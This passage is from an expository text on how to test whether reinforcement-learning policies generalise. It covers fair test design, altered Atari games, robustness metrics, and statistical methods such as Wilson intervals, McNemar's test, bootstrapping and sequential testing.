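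The choice of factors can also change the kind of test. An orange duck is a new combination if "orange" is a category. But if colour is three numbers for red, green and blue light, a new shade may lie between two familiar ones, and the test becomes one of interpolation. Hill and colleagues concede that one can always describe their results as interpolation. For agents with pretrained components, the kind of test also depends on which training data counts. Lin and colleagues gave one agent a text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and the agent earned an average reward of 6.9 with five colours that were new values in the navigation task. However, the words for those colours had presumably appeared many times in CLIP's training data.

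Even a high score on well-chosen combinations does not show how the policy achieved it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation Is Hard* (2025) studies this problem using puzzles modelled on ARC, a collection of reasoning problems on coloured grids. Three common kinds of network failed the out-of-distribution tests, and two architectures designed for the puzzles passed them. But the paper shows that a network can score almost perfectly on such a test without having learned the features that composition requires, and it recommends examining the features as well as the score.

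Lin and colleagues plotted how the text encoders represented their 25 colour and shape pairs. CLIP's representations separated neatly by colour along one axis and by shape along another. Those of BERT, a model trained only on text, overlapped heavily, and the agent that used BERT had not reached the criterion on held-out pairs after 200,000 episodes. However, the plots describe only the input to the policy, and a policy that receives colour and shape neatly separated can still learn a separate response for each pair.

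## Whether the changed task is a fair test

Suppose the robot has learned to carry full mugs across a level floor and empty mugs up the stairs. When it has to carry a full mug upstairs, its success rate falls from 90% to 50%. The policy may have generalised poorly. But the new task may also be harder, so that no policy controlling this robot could succeed more than 55% of the time. Or the robot may lack information it needs, such as how full the mug is, if its camera doesn't show this. The score alone does not distinguish between these explanations, and only the first is a fault in what the policy learned.

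### One policy for both conditions

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a fair benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Supervised learning meets this condition almost automatically, because the correct label for a photograph of a dog is the same in training and testing. In sequential tasks, however, a change in the environment can alter the best action without altering the observation.

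Irpan and Song's example is a simulated robot whose observations contain only its current joint positions and velocities. If gravity varies between environments, the best motor commands for the same observation differ, so a policy that acts on the current observation alone cannot be optimal under both low and high gravity. Changing the background texture of a CoinRun level does not cause this problem, because the best action stays the same.

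An unannounced change of reward also breaks the principle. Suppose the robot earns 1 for putting a mug on the table throughout training. The tester then moves the reward to the shelf without changing anything the robot can see. If the robot makes one delivery per episode, always to the table or the shelf, and chooses the table with probability $q$, it earns $q$ on average in training and $1-q$ in the test, ignoring discounting. A perfect training score therefore guarantees a test score of zero, so the test score does not measure how well the policy generalises.

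Irpan and Song describe restoring the principle by adding the hidden parameter to the observation, or by giving the policy a memory of past observations and actions from which it can infer the parameter. A robot with memory can work out the strength of gravity from how quickly its leg falls. In the mug task, the designer could put a lamp over the rewarded place. But if the lamp hung over the table in every training episode, the robot would be unable to learn what it meant. The principle requires only that a suitable policy exists, so training may still provide too little evidence to find it.

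Memory can also help with the moved reward if the robot can tell whether a delivery earned anything and has time for another. Suppose each attempt takes 50 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that tries the table first and then the shelf earns about 0.61 in training and 0.37 in the test. A robot that was told about the change would earn 0.61 in both. No policy can do that without being told, so the strict principle still fails, but the test is usable if the tester compares test scores with 0.37. If a policy scores 0.61 in training and 0 in the test, 0.24 of the drop comes from missing information, and at most 0.37 comes from not trying somewhere else.

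### When a good policy changes course

Even if the observation contains everything an agent needs, an agent trained in only a few contexts may not know how to read it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so following the map is the better strategy there. In new zoos it will misread some maps. If it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to look through the windows, but maximising return in the training zoos will not teach it to do that.

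They formalise the problem as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable decision process in which the hidden part is what the agent has not been able to learn. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the evidence from the training contexts. Combined with a prior, this evidence gives a probability $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ for each environment $\mathcal{M}$ that the agent might be in. An episode begins with a draw from this distribution. The agent then acts in the chosen environment without being told which one it is. The return of a policy $\pi$ in this process is

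$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its return in environment $\mathcal{M}$. If the prior is right, this equals the policy's expected return at test time.

Suppose a sign in each kitchen shows which of two cupboards holds the mugs. The robot reads the signs in its training kitchens perfectly. Given its training, the sign in a new kitchen means the left cupboard with probability 0.6 and the right with 0.4. The robot loses one point each time it opens the wrong cupboard, and it may then try again, up to 100 times.

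| Strategy in the new kitchen | Success on first try | Success by second try | Expected wrong tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep opening the left cupboard | 60% | 60% | 40 |
| Open the left, then switch if it is wrong | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Choose at random each time, left with probability 0.55 | 51% | 76% | 0.98 |

The third strategy is the best available to a robot without memory. If it opens the left cupboard with probability $q$, the expected number of wrong tries is $0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q) - 1$, which is smallest when $q : (1-q) = \sqrt{0.6} : \sqrt{0.4}$. Ghosh and colleagues derive the same square-root rule for any number of options.

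All three strategies get a perfect score in training, where the robot is certain about every sign and never needs a second try. The first two also read new signs equally well. Both would score 60% on a test that allows only one try, but their scores would differ by 40 percentage points on a test that allows two. Episode length and the robot's memory therefore affect the measured generalisation, even when the robot's ability to read signs stays the same.

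Ghosh and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment with photographs of clothing. The agent had to keep guessing the label of one image until it was right, and lost a point for each wrong guess. A standard DQN agent repeated its first wrong guess indefinitely. Two modified versions performed as well in training but better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

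The best policy may even take actions that are not optimal in any possible environment. For example, the zookeeper would never need to look through a window if it knew which zoo it was in. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a general substitute for this policy, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

LEEP trains several policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each one for disagreeing with the combined policy. It was tested on four Procgen games, chosen because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them. After training on 200 levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of three games and about as well on the fourth. When PPO was trained on only 50 levels of the maze game, its test return fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's. This did not happen with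 LEEP. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less. The theory behind LEEP covers policies without memory, so the method aims to choose randomly among options with well-judged probabilities rather than to try each one in turn.

Test scores should be compared with the best score a policy could achieve given its training evidence, which may be well below a perfect score. But this best achievable score depends on the prior over environments. Ghosh and colleagues' result assumes that the true environment is drawn from that prior, and a tester violates this assumption by deliberately picking an environment that the training evidence made improbable.

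### Similar environments can still be hard

It would be convenient if a test were fair whenever its environments closely resembled those of training. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that resemblance is not enough. They consider environments with the same states and actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a total reward of at most 1. Let $\xi_r$ be the largest difference between two environments in the reward for the same action in the same state, and $\xi_{tr}$ the largest difference in the probability of where that action leads. A classical result then limits how much the return $V$ of any policy $\pi$ can differ between them:

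$$|V_1(\pi) - V_2(\pi)| \le H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

If environments have identical transitions and their rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's return over a 100-step episode differs by at most 0.01 between them, so a policy that solves one practically solves the others. If the rewards differ by up to 0.01 per step, the bound is 1, which is the full range of possible returns, so it doesn't limit how much the return can change.

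Malik and colleagues construct a family of environments whose rewards differ by roughly $1/H$. The transitions are identical and deterministic, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment. The learner can solve any single environment quickly and can try any action in any state without having to get there first. Yet finding a policy that does nearly as well on average as the best simple (linear) one can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the episode length $H$ or with the number of features describing each state and action. Roughly, the environments form a branching tree of decisions, and the small reward differences are enough to hide the path that is optimal in all of them. With two actions and 50 steps, such a tree has about $10^{15}$ paths. The same result holds if the rewards are identical and the transition probabilities differ by about $1/H$.

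This family satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality because a single policy is optimal in every environment. A benchmark can therefore pass Irpan and Song's check and still be impossible for any efficient learner to solve.

Malik and colleagues also give a condition under which efficient generalisation is possible. One policy must be nearly optimal from *every* state in all the environments, and the environments must share deterministic transitions. In a set of kitchens, for example, the same policy must be nearly optimal whether a robot starts at the front door or beside the fridge. Their algorithm builds a plan one step at a time, choosing the action with the highest average estimated value over a sample of environments. The number of trials grows only polynomially, and the rewards may differ by any amount as long as the shared policy remains nearly optimal.

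They describe the positive result as preliminary and far from practice. The negative result concerns a constructed worst case, so it does not show that ordinary families of kitchens or games are this hard. It does mean that failure in a similar-looking environment is not necessarily evidence of a bad algorithm.

### Three controls

A tester cannot usually calculate the best achievable score, but controls can narrow down the explanations for a low one.

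| Control | What a good result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new agent on the test condition | The changed task is learnable with the same inputs and network | Whether an agent could do it without practising there |
| Let people play both versions | Somebody can cope with the change after little practice | Whether the agent's training supplied the knowledge that people used |
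| Make the test easier than training | Added difficulty does not explain a drop | Whether the agent had any reason to treat the change as harmless |

The agents that Witty and colleagues trained separately on each altered version of Amidar were a retrained control, but such a control does not detect missing information. In the moved-reward example, an agent retrained with the reward on the shelf would go straight there and earn 0.61, although the original agent had no way of knowing to do so. The tester can check for this by training a single agent on a mix of both conditions, with the same observations. If the separately trained agents succeed and this one fails, the observations probably do not reveal which condition applies, although the agent may also have had too little capacity or training.

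### Altered Atari games

Blüml and colleagues combined the human control with easier tests in HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so they altered the console's memory (RAM) during play, which let them recolour objects, remove enemies, stop cars or change a maze while leaving the rest of the game unchanged.

They tested agents on 17 games. Their list contains 32 variations, though the paper's text also gives the number as 30. The pixel-based agents were DQN and three relatives of it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which uses a larger network and trains on experience from many copies of the game. Other agents received information about the objects on screen, such as their outlines or positions. All the agents had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, which is more than 900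 hours of play at 60 frames per second.

For the human comparison, 160 people completed an online study, and the analysis used 128 of them (the paper gives 134 in one place). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and one variation for 15 minutes. From the original to the variation, scores rose sharply in 11 games and clearly in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars replaced two of the banks, and more in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

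The table gives scores for seven of the games before and after the change. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results, calculated separately for each person in the human study.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
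| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Asterix: different character | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |

Every type of agent lost performance when averaged over all the variations. SCoBots, which use decision trees over object positions, lost the least, at about 20%. IMPALA's average was still higher than that of expert human players. Giving agents information about objects helped much more when colours changed than when gameplay changed.

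Blüml and colleagues measure the change in each player's score after subtracting what a random player would get. On this measure, people's scores rose by about 55% in the altered Pong and PPO's fell by about 85%. But people were still losing the game heavily, only three points ahead of PPO. In Space Invaders, people improved and both agents declined, but the agents still scored far higher. The comparison therefore measures how well players keep a skill when the game changes, and is weak evidence of who plays the altered game better.

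Some of the variations are also not clearly easier. Blüml and colleagues define a simplification as a change that does not lower human performance. They count all 15 variations as simplifications, although human performance fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. They suggest that fatigue, or habits tied to the old maze, may explain the drop in Ms. Pac-Man. In Asterix, a random player's score rose from 219 to 2,062, so part of everyone's increase probably came from points being easier to score. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys makes it safer to reach the young kangaroo, but it also removes the points for punching monkeys. An agent that had learned to collect those points would have nothing to do, and its failure may reflect goal misgeneralisation rather than lost skill.

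Small details of a change can also reverse the result. HackAtari has a second version of Freeway with stopped cars, labelled "edge", in which PPO improved from 31 to 39 and IMPALA fell from 33 to 11. In the other version, PPO failed and IMPALA did well. It would therefore be too broad to conclude that either agent cannot cope with stopped cars. One possible reason for the low scores is that the agents receive only the last four frames. If the chicken is stuck and nothing else moves, these frames are identical, so the agent has no record of how long it has been waiting. It may then repeat a useless action, as the DQN agent did with its wrong labels.

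No agent was trained on the altered games. A control agent retrained on the altered game would be especially useful in Bank Heist, where all the pixel-based agents and a random player scored zero.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The altered Pong gives the clearest evidence about why an agent failed. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work that Blüml and colleagues build on had found that agents used this clue to return the ball. The clue is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts good actions in training but is not what makes them good. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which misleadingly suggested that it was following the game as a person would.

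Blüml and colleagues removed the clue by holding the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, which they detected from the memory value for the ball's horizontal speed. The ball was still visible and the agent still had to return it in the same way. If anything, the opponent should have been easier to beat, because it had less time to get into position. DQN's score nevertheless fell from 19 to −15 and i-DQN's from 19 to −18, on a scale from −21 to 21. IMPALA lost only three points, and a version of PPO that received masks of the objects instead of the full picture fell from 18 to 12.

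Added difficulty is a poor explanation for these results. The unfamiliar sight of a motionless paddle might have confused the agents even if they had not been using the paddle to locate the ball. The earlier finding makes it more likely that they were using this shortcut, but the score in this one variation is not enough to rule out confusion.

### Whether human ease is a fair standard

People come to an Atari game already knowing that a stationary car can't run anyone over and that a boxer in red shorts hits as hard as one in white. An agent that has only ever controlled a white boxer has no such knowledge. In the terms of Ghosh and colleagues, its training is compatible both with a world in which colour shows which boxer to control and with one in which colour means nothing. When people cope easily with a changed game, this shows only that the screen and human knowledge together are enough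 to play it. An agent with the screen and 200 million frames of the original game may still lack the information it needs.

The people in the study may also have received more information about the test than the agents did. The paper reproduces an instruction page for Freeway that explains the aim of the game and states that all the cars are stopped, although the consent form referred to "unknown changes". The agents received no such notice. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' parameters were frozen.

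Another problem is that everybody played the original first, so the improvement on the variation reflects both an easier game and extra practice. A group that played only the original would have separated the two effects. In Boxing, people scored slightly below a random player in both versions, so their small improvement is hardly evidence that they had a skill and kept it. These weaknesses matter less in games with very large human gains, such as Kangaroo, where scores rose more than fivefold.

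Whether the human standard is fair depends on what the tester wants to know. It is reasonable for someone deciding whether to let a robot work in a kitchen, because the people there will expect the robot to cope with a repainted cupboard even if its training never covered such changes. For someone comparing learning algorithms, the standard is much less fair, because it penalises an algorithm for lacking knowledge that its data did not contain. Varied training would make the comparison fairer. An agent trained with boxers in ten colours would have good evidence that colour did not matter, so if it failed with an eleventh, we would learn much more from its failure about how it learns.

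## Scores and statistical uncertainty

Even on a fair test, the choice of score can change which policy looks more robust, and an apparent difference between two policies may be due to chance.

### Five measures and a driving test

Let $J_{\text{train}}$ be a policy's average return under its training conditions and $J_{\text{test}}$ its average return after a change. Five measures are in common use:

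- The test return is $J_{\text{test}}$ itself.
- The generalisation gap is $J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}$.
- Retention is $J_{\text{test}} / J_{\text{train}}$, usually given as a percentage. Many papers report the percentage lost instead.
- The worst-case score is the lowest average return among all the conditions tested.
- A severity profile gives the test return at each level of a change, for example on floors with 80%, 60% and 40% of the usual friction.

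A small gap does not imply competence. As Kirk and colleagues note, a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero. A robot that moves its motors at random almost never fetches the mug, whether the floor is dry or wet. The gap also loses its meaning if the change makes points easier or harder to earn. In the altered Asterix, where points were easier to score, even a random player had a large negative gap.

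Retention has a different weakness because it depends on where the scale starts. In the altered Pong, IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, a retention of 67%. Measured from Pong's minimum score of −21, the same scores become 30 and 27, a retention of 90%. If the training return is zero or negative, retention is meaningless.

The gap and retention can both favour the policy that performs worse. Wibowo and colleagues' reanalysis of the RL-ViGen benchmark includes results from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows returns for five of the seven methods. The training returns are approximate, as in the Adroit results.

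| Method | Training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New road layouts | Gap, hard weather | Retention, hard weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92.43 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 | 47 | 49% |
| DrQ | 38.37 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 15 | 60% |
| SVEA | 90.42 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3.3 | 68 | 24% |
| PIE-G | 90.08 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 | 68 | 24% |
| CURL | 87.24 | 34 | 4.7 | 1.1 | −2.5 | 86 | 1% |

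In hard weather, DrQ's return falls from 38.37 in training to 23, and SRM's falls from 92.43 to 45. DrQ has the smaller gap and retains the larger share of its return. However, its return could not fall as far because it started at less than half of SRM's. SRM still earns almost twice as much in hard weather, so it is the better choice for driving in those conditions.

Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as an additional measure, to separate algorithms with very similar test returns or to help users who care more about predictable performance than about the highest average. The second use is legitimate, for example when a company has to promise that its robot will do about as well in a customer's kitchen as in the laboratory.

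The worst-case score depends on which conditions are tested. Over the three kinds of weather, SRM's worst return is 45 and DrQ's is 22. When the new road layouts are included, SRM's worst return is 13 and DrQ's is 16, the best of all seven methods. This three-point difference is weak evidence that DrQ is better on the larger set of conditions. Adding conditions can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so scores from tests with different conditions are not comparable.

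The severity profile shows another reversal, with SVEA earning the highest returns in easy and medium weather but less than half of SRM's in hard weather. The averages over the three levels, 66 for SRM and 62 for SVEA, hide SVEA's drop in hard weather. The labels also do not always match difficulty, since DrQ did slightly better in "hard" weather than in "medium". The most useful report is therefore a table of returns in training and in every tested condition, because readers can use it to calculate whichever measure they need.

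### The drop and the recovery

If the agent keeps learning after a change, one number cannot describe both how far its performance fell and how well it recovered. Wibowo and colleagues try to summarise the recovery in a *shift adaptation score* (SAS). They rescale performance to between 0 and 1, then compare a window before the change with a window of length $H$ after it. $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ are the average rescaled performance in the two windows, $Z_{\min}$ is the lowest value after the change, and $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the value at the end of the second window. The recovery time $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the time from the change until the agent reaches a chosen target after its lowest point. It is 0 if no recovery was necessary and $H$ if the agent never reached the target.

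An intermediate quantity moves the average after the change part of the way towards the average before it:

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,\big(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}}\big)$$

The score combines this with the end point and a penalty for slow recovery:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,\big(1 - (Z_{\text{end}} - Z_{\min})\big)\big(1 - Z_{\text{end}}\big)}$$

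Very different histories can produce nearly the same score. In both of the following examples from the grid-world experiment, $H$ covers all 150 episodes after the change and the target success rate is 0.9. In the first, the PPO agent's window on the grid shifted by one cell. In the second, the A2C agent's outputs were rounded before it chose an action. The values are averages over five training runs.

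| | PPO, slipped window | A2C, rounded outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 0.733 | 0.813 |
| Average after the change | 0.756 | 0.820 |
| Lowest point | 0.540 | 0.756 |
| End point | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Recovery time (episodes) | 86.6 | 60.0 |
| SAS | 0.733 | 0.736 |

PPO's performance dipped and then rose well above its starting level, while A2C's hardly changed. An operator who cannot tolerate a temporary drop would choose A2C, and one who cares about the final level would choose PPO. A2C's recovery time is hard to interpret. An average of exactly 60 episodes would result if three runs needed no recovery and two never recovered, and then no run would have taken close to 60 episodes to recover.

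The formula also partly rewards good performance before the change, which is questionable in a measure of adaptation. Suppose two agents both average 0.5 after a change, but one averaged 0.9 before it and the other averaged 0.5. $Z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.63 for the agent whose performance fell and 0.50 for the agent whose performance stayed the same. A deeper low point also reduces the penalty if the end point and recovery time are unchanged. Wibowo and colleagues recommend publishing the components next to the score, and the components are more informative than the score itself.

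They report the immediate drop separately, as the first measurement after the change minus the last one before it. The agent has not yet learned from the new conditions at that point, so this should correspond to a zero-shot test. But the measurements in the grid world are success rates over the preceding 50 episodes, and one new episode can change such a rate by at most 0.02. For DQN with the slipped window, the immediate drop is 0.016, although its success rate later fell from about 0.96 to a low of 0.17. Because 0.016 is close to the 0.02 limit, it gives almost no information about the size of the real drop.

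A better procedure is to stop learning when the conditions change and run the frozen policy for a few hundred episodes under both the old and the new conditions. The difference in score is the immediate drop. To measure recovery, learning can then resume from the same point in two copies of the policy, one with the change and one without.

### Runs, contexts and episodes

A tester can repeat an experiment at three levels. Retraining from a new random seed shows how much the result depends on luck in training. Testing in more contexts, such as kitchens, shows how much the result varies between contexts. Running more episodes in the same kitchen averages out chance events such as a slipping handle. Papers often report only the total number of episodes, which can make a result look far more certain than it is.

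Suppose one policy succeeds in 70% of episodes on average over all kitchens, but its success rate varies between kitchens with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance between kitchens is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The variance of a single episode in a random kitchen is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, which leaves 0.17 for chance within a kitchen. With $C$ kitchens and $E$ episodes in each, the variance of the measured average is

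$$\frac{0.04}{C} + \frac{0.17}{C E}$$

Dividing 0.21 by this variance gives the number of independent tests, each in a new kitchen, that would be equally informative.

| Kitchens | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 8.6 | 28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 6.3 | 52 |
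| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 1,000 |

A thousand episodes in ten kitchens provide about as much information about generalisation as one episode in each of 50 kitchens, and a hundred thousand episodes in the same ten kitchens would provide hardly more. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 70% plus or minus 3 points, whereas using the ten kitchen averages gives an interval of about plus or minus 15 points.

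This calculation assumes that the ten kitchens are a sample from a larger population. If the robot will only ever work in those ten, the variation between kitchens adds no uncertainty and the narrow interval is right.

The same problem arises whenever one trial affects the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, does not reset the scene between jobs, so each job starts with the scene as the earlier ones left it. The paper warns that treating these jobs as independent underestimates the uncertainty. It recommends using whole evaluation runs as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence between jobs. It also cautions that the usual corrections for clustered data can be unreliable when there are few runs.

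All the episodes in the table come from one policy, and a second policy trained with the same algorithm might score 50%. Testing in more kitchens would not measure this variation between training runs. Testing one policy is enough to decide whether to deploy it, but a claim that one *algorithm* generalises better than another needs several training runs of each. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, the robot benchmark The Colosseum evaluated hundreds of test sets with one training seed and one evaluation seed per baseline.

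### Combining many tasks

Reinforcement learning researchers often test agents on a suite of games or tasks but train each agent only a few times, because training takes a lot of computation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how this affects published comparisons. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game, and then drew small sets of runs from the results to imitate ordinary papers. The usual summary score, the median over games, varied so much between sets that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs to estimate it precisely. It was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, the median from 5 runs differed from the median from 100 runs by about a third of the algorithm's average advantage over a rival.

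They recommend the *interquartile mean* instead. The researcher puts the scores from all runs and all tasks into one list, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. An extreme score on one game has little influence, and the result varies less from one set of runs to another than a median does.

A *stratified bootstrap* gives an interval for the interquartile mean. For each task, a program draws as many runs as the researcher has for that task, at random and with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the interquartile mean of the combined sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In Agarwal and colleagues' checks, the method worked well with ten runs per task but gave intervals that were too narrow with three.

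The interquartile mean has a serious drawback for tests of generalisation, because it discards the lowest quarter of scores, which may contain the failures that matter. Suppose a policy scores 0, 0, 80, 80, 80, 80, 90 and 90 under eight changes. Its interquartile mean is 80, and it would still be 80 if both zeros were 80s. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, where the two zeros would be visible.

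The bootstrap redraws runs within each task but keeps the tasks fixed, so its interval estimates how the result might differ with new training runs on those tasks. The interval leaves out the between-kitchen variation from the calculation above. To include that variation, the researcher would have to redraw the test contexts too.

Small samples have affected published claims about generalisation. Agarwal and colleagues used ten runs per game on Procgen to estimate the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game. For UCB-DrAC, whose creators had claimed that it improved on PLR, the probability of beating PLR was only 40–50%. For several other claimed improvements, the probability was 50–70%.

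### Eighteen successes against fourteen

Trials on a real robot take time and somebody has to reset the scene, so 20 attempts per policy are common. Suppose policy A succeeds in 18 of 20 kitchens and policy B in 14 of 20 different ones. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for success rates of generated robot policies, gives the range of true success rates compatible with $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials. With $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

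$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For A, $\hat p$ is 0.9. The first two terms of the numerator add up to 0.996, the term after the ± is 0.163 and the denominator is 1.192, so the interval runs from 70% to 97%. For B, the same calculation gives an interval from 48% to 85%.

The tester needs an interval for the difference between the two policies, because they can differ clearly even if their separate intervals overlap a little. Newcombe's method, which combines the ends of the two Wilson intervals, gives −5 to +43 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.24 that chance alone would divide 32 successes and 8 failures at least this unevenly. The data favour A but are compatible with B being slightly better, and also with A being better by 40 points.

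*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that distinguishing true success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, if the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same formula, distinguishing 70% from 90% takes 62 trials per policy. With 20 trials per policy, a tester can detect only very large differences.

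### Testing both policies on the same tasks

Testing both policies on the same tasks usually gives a more precise comparison, because a hard kitchen then lowers both scores. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares robot policies this way on 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated suite that changes cameras, lighting and other conditions. During training, the paper's own policy, JAM, learns to predict features of a future camera image, while the baseline, ImageWAM, learns to generate the image itself. Both use the same network architecture when controlling the robot.

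With changed cameras, JAM alone succeeded on 71 tasks and ImageWAM alone on 9. The published success rates, 83.8% and 57.9%, imply 240 camera tasks in all:

| | ImageWAM succeeds | ImageWAM fails |
|---|---|---|
| **JAM succeeds** | 130 | 71 |
| **JAM fails** | 9 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the 80 tasks on which the policies had different outcomes. If the policies were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 71 to 9 would then be about $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The 160 tasks on which the policies agreed give no information about which is better, but they affect the size of the difference, which is $(71-9)/240$, or about 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 32 points. Without the pairing, the tester would have needed about 40% more tasks for the same precision.

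Agarwal and colleagues advise reporting such intervals rather than labelling results "significant" or "not significant", because even a trivial difference becomes significant with a large enough sample. Here the interval and the test agree. For another pair of policies in the same paper, built on a different network, the camera tasks split 31 to 28, which chance could easily produce.

Over all 1,506 tasks, JAM's advantage over ImageWAM was 14.7 points, with an interval of 12.2 to 17.1. Yu and colleagues calculated this interval by resampling the tasks for one trained policy of each kind, so it does not include variation between training runs. They trained JAM three times, and its success rate varied by about 0.4 points, but they do not report repeated training of ImageWAM. If ImageWAM varies about as little, retraining would not overturn a lead of this size. The interval may also be too narrow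 because it treats the tasks as independent, although many are altered versions of the same original tasks.

### Looking at the results early

A tester running robot trials by hand will be tempted to check the results along the way and stop once the difference looks convincing. With an ordinary significance test, this greatly increases the risk of a false alarm. If two policies are equally good and the tester checks at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the probability of finding a "significant" difference at some point is about 19%.

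A sequential test lets the tester check the results repeatedly and decide each time whether to continue, while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at the chosen level. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) introduces one for comparing robot policies. In simulations and on real robots, this test needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods. The reduction was largest when the policies performed similarly and the comparison therefore took longest.

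A follow-up, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), extends the approach to graded scores, such as how much of a task the robot completed. A robot that drops the mug a centimetre from the table then scores higher than one that never moved. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that sequential testing with graded scores can reduce trials on real hardware by about 45%, and that detecting one difference took 18 trials with a continuous score, compared with 80 when each trial was scored as success or failure. The graded score must measure something the user cares about.

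A Wilson interval assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance, so it is unsuitable when the tester stops early. The tester can instead report a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. Neither method corrects for dependence between trials, so 40 episodes in two kitchens still provide evidence from only two kitchens.

### Choosing a policy by its test score

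Training usually produces many saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and the designer has to pick one. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70% in the changed kitchen and the designer tries each one 20 times. The best of the ten will score 17 out of 20 on average, or 85%. If the designer publishes that score, it will be 15 percentage points above the true success rate because of luck.

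More trials would reduce the role of luck, but if the checkpoints really do differ, the designer will still pick the one that happens to suit this kitchen, and its score will overestimate its performance in other kitchens. The same bias arises when the designer uses scores from this kitchen to choose a learning rate, a network size or a method of altering training images. Once the changed kitchen has influenced any such choice, it has become a *validation set*, a set of cases for choosing between versions. The result is then no longer strictly zero-shot, even if the policy never trained in that kitchen, because the designer has used information from the test.

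The choice of evaluation procedure can greatly affect Atari results. Some researchers reported the highest score during training, while others reported the score at the end. CURL, an algorithm evaluated in a way similar to the first, appeared to beat an older algorithm called DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER using CURL's procedure, DER scored far above CURL's published result, and their comparison under equal conditions strongly favoured DER.

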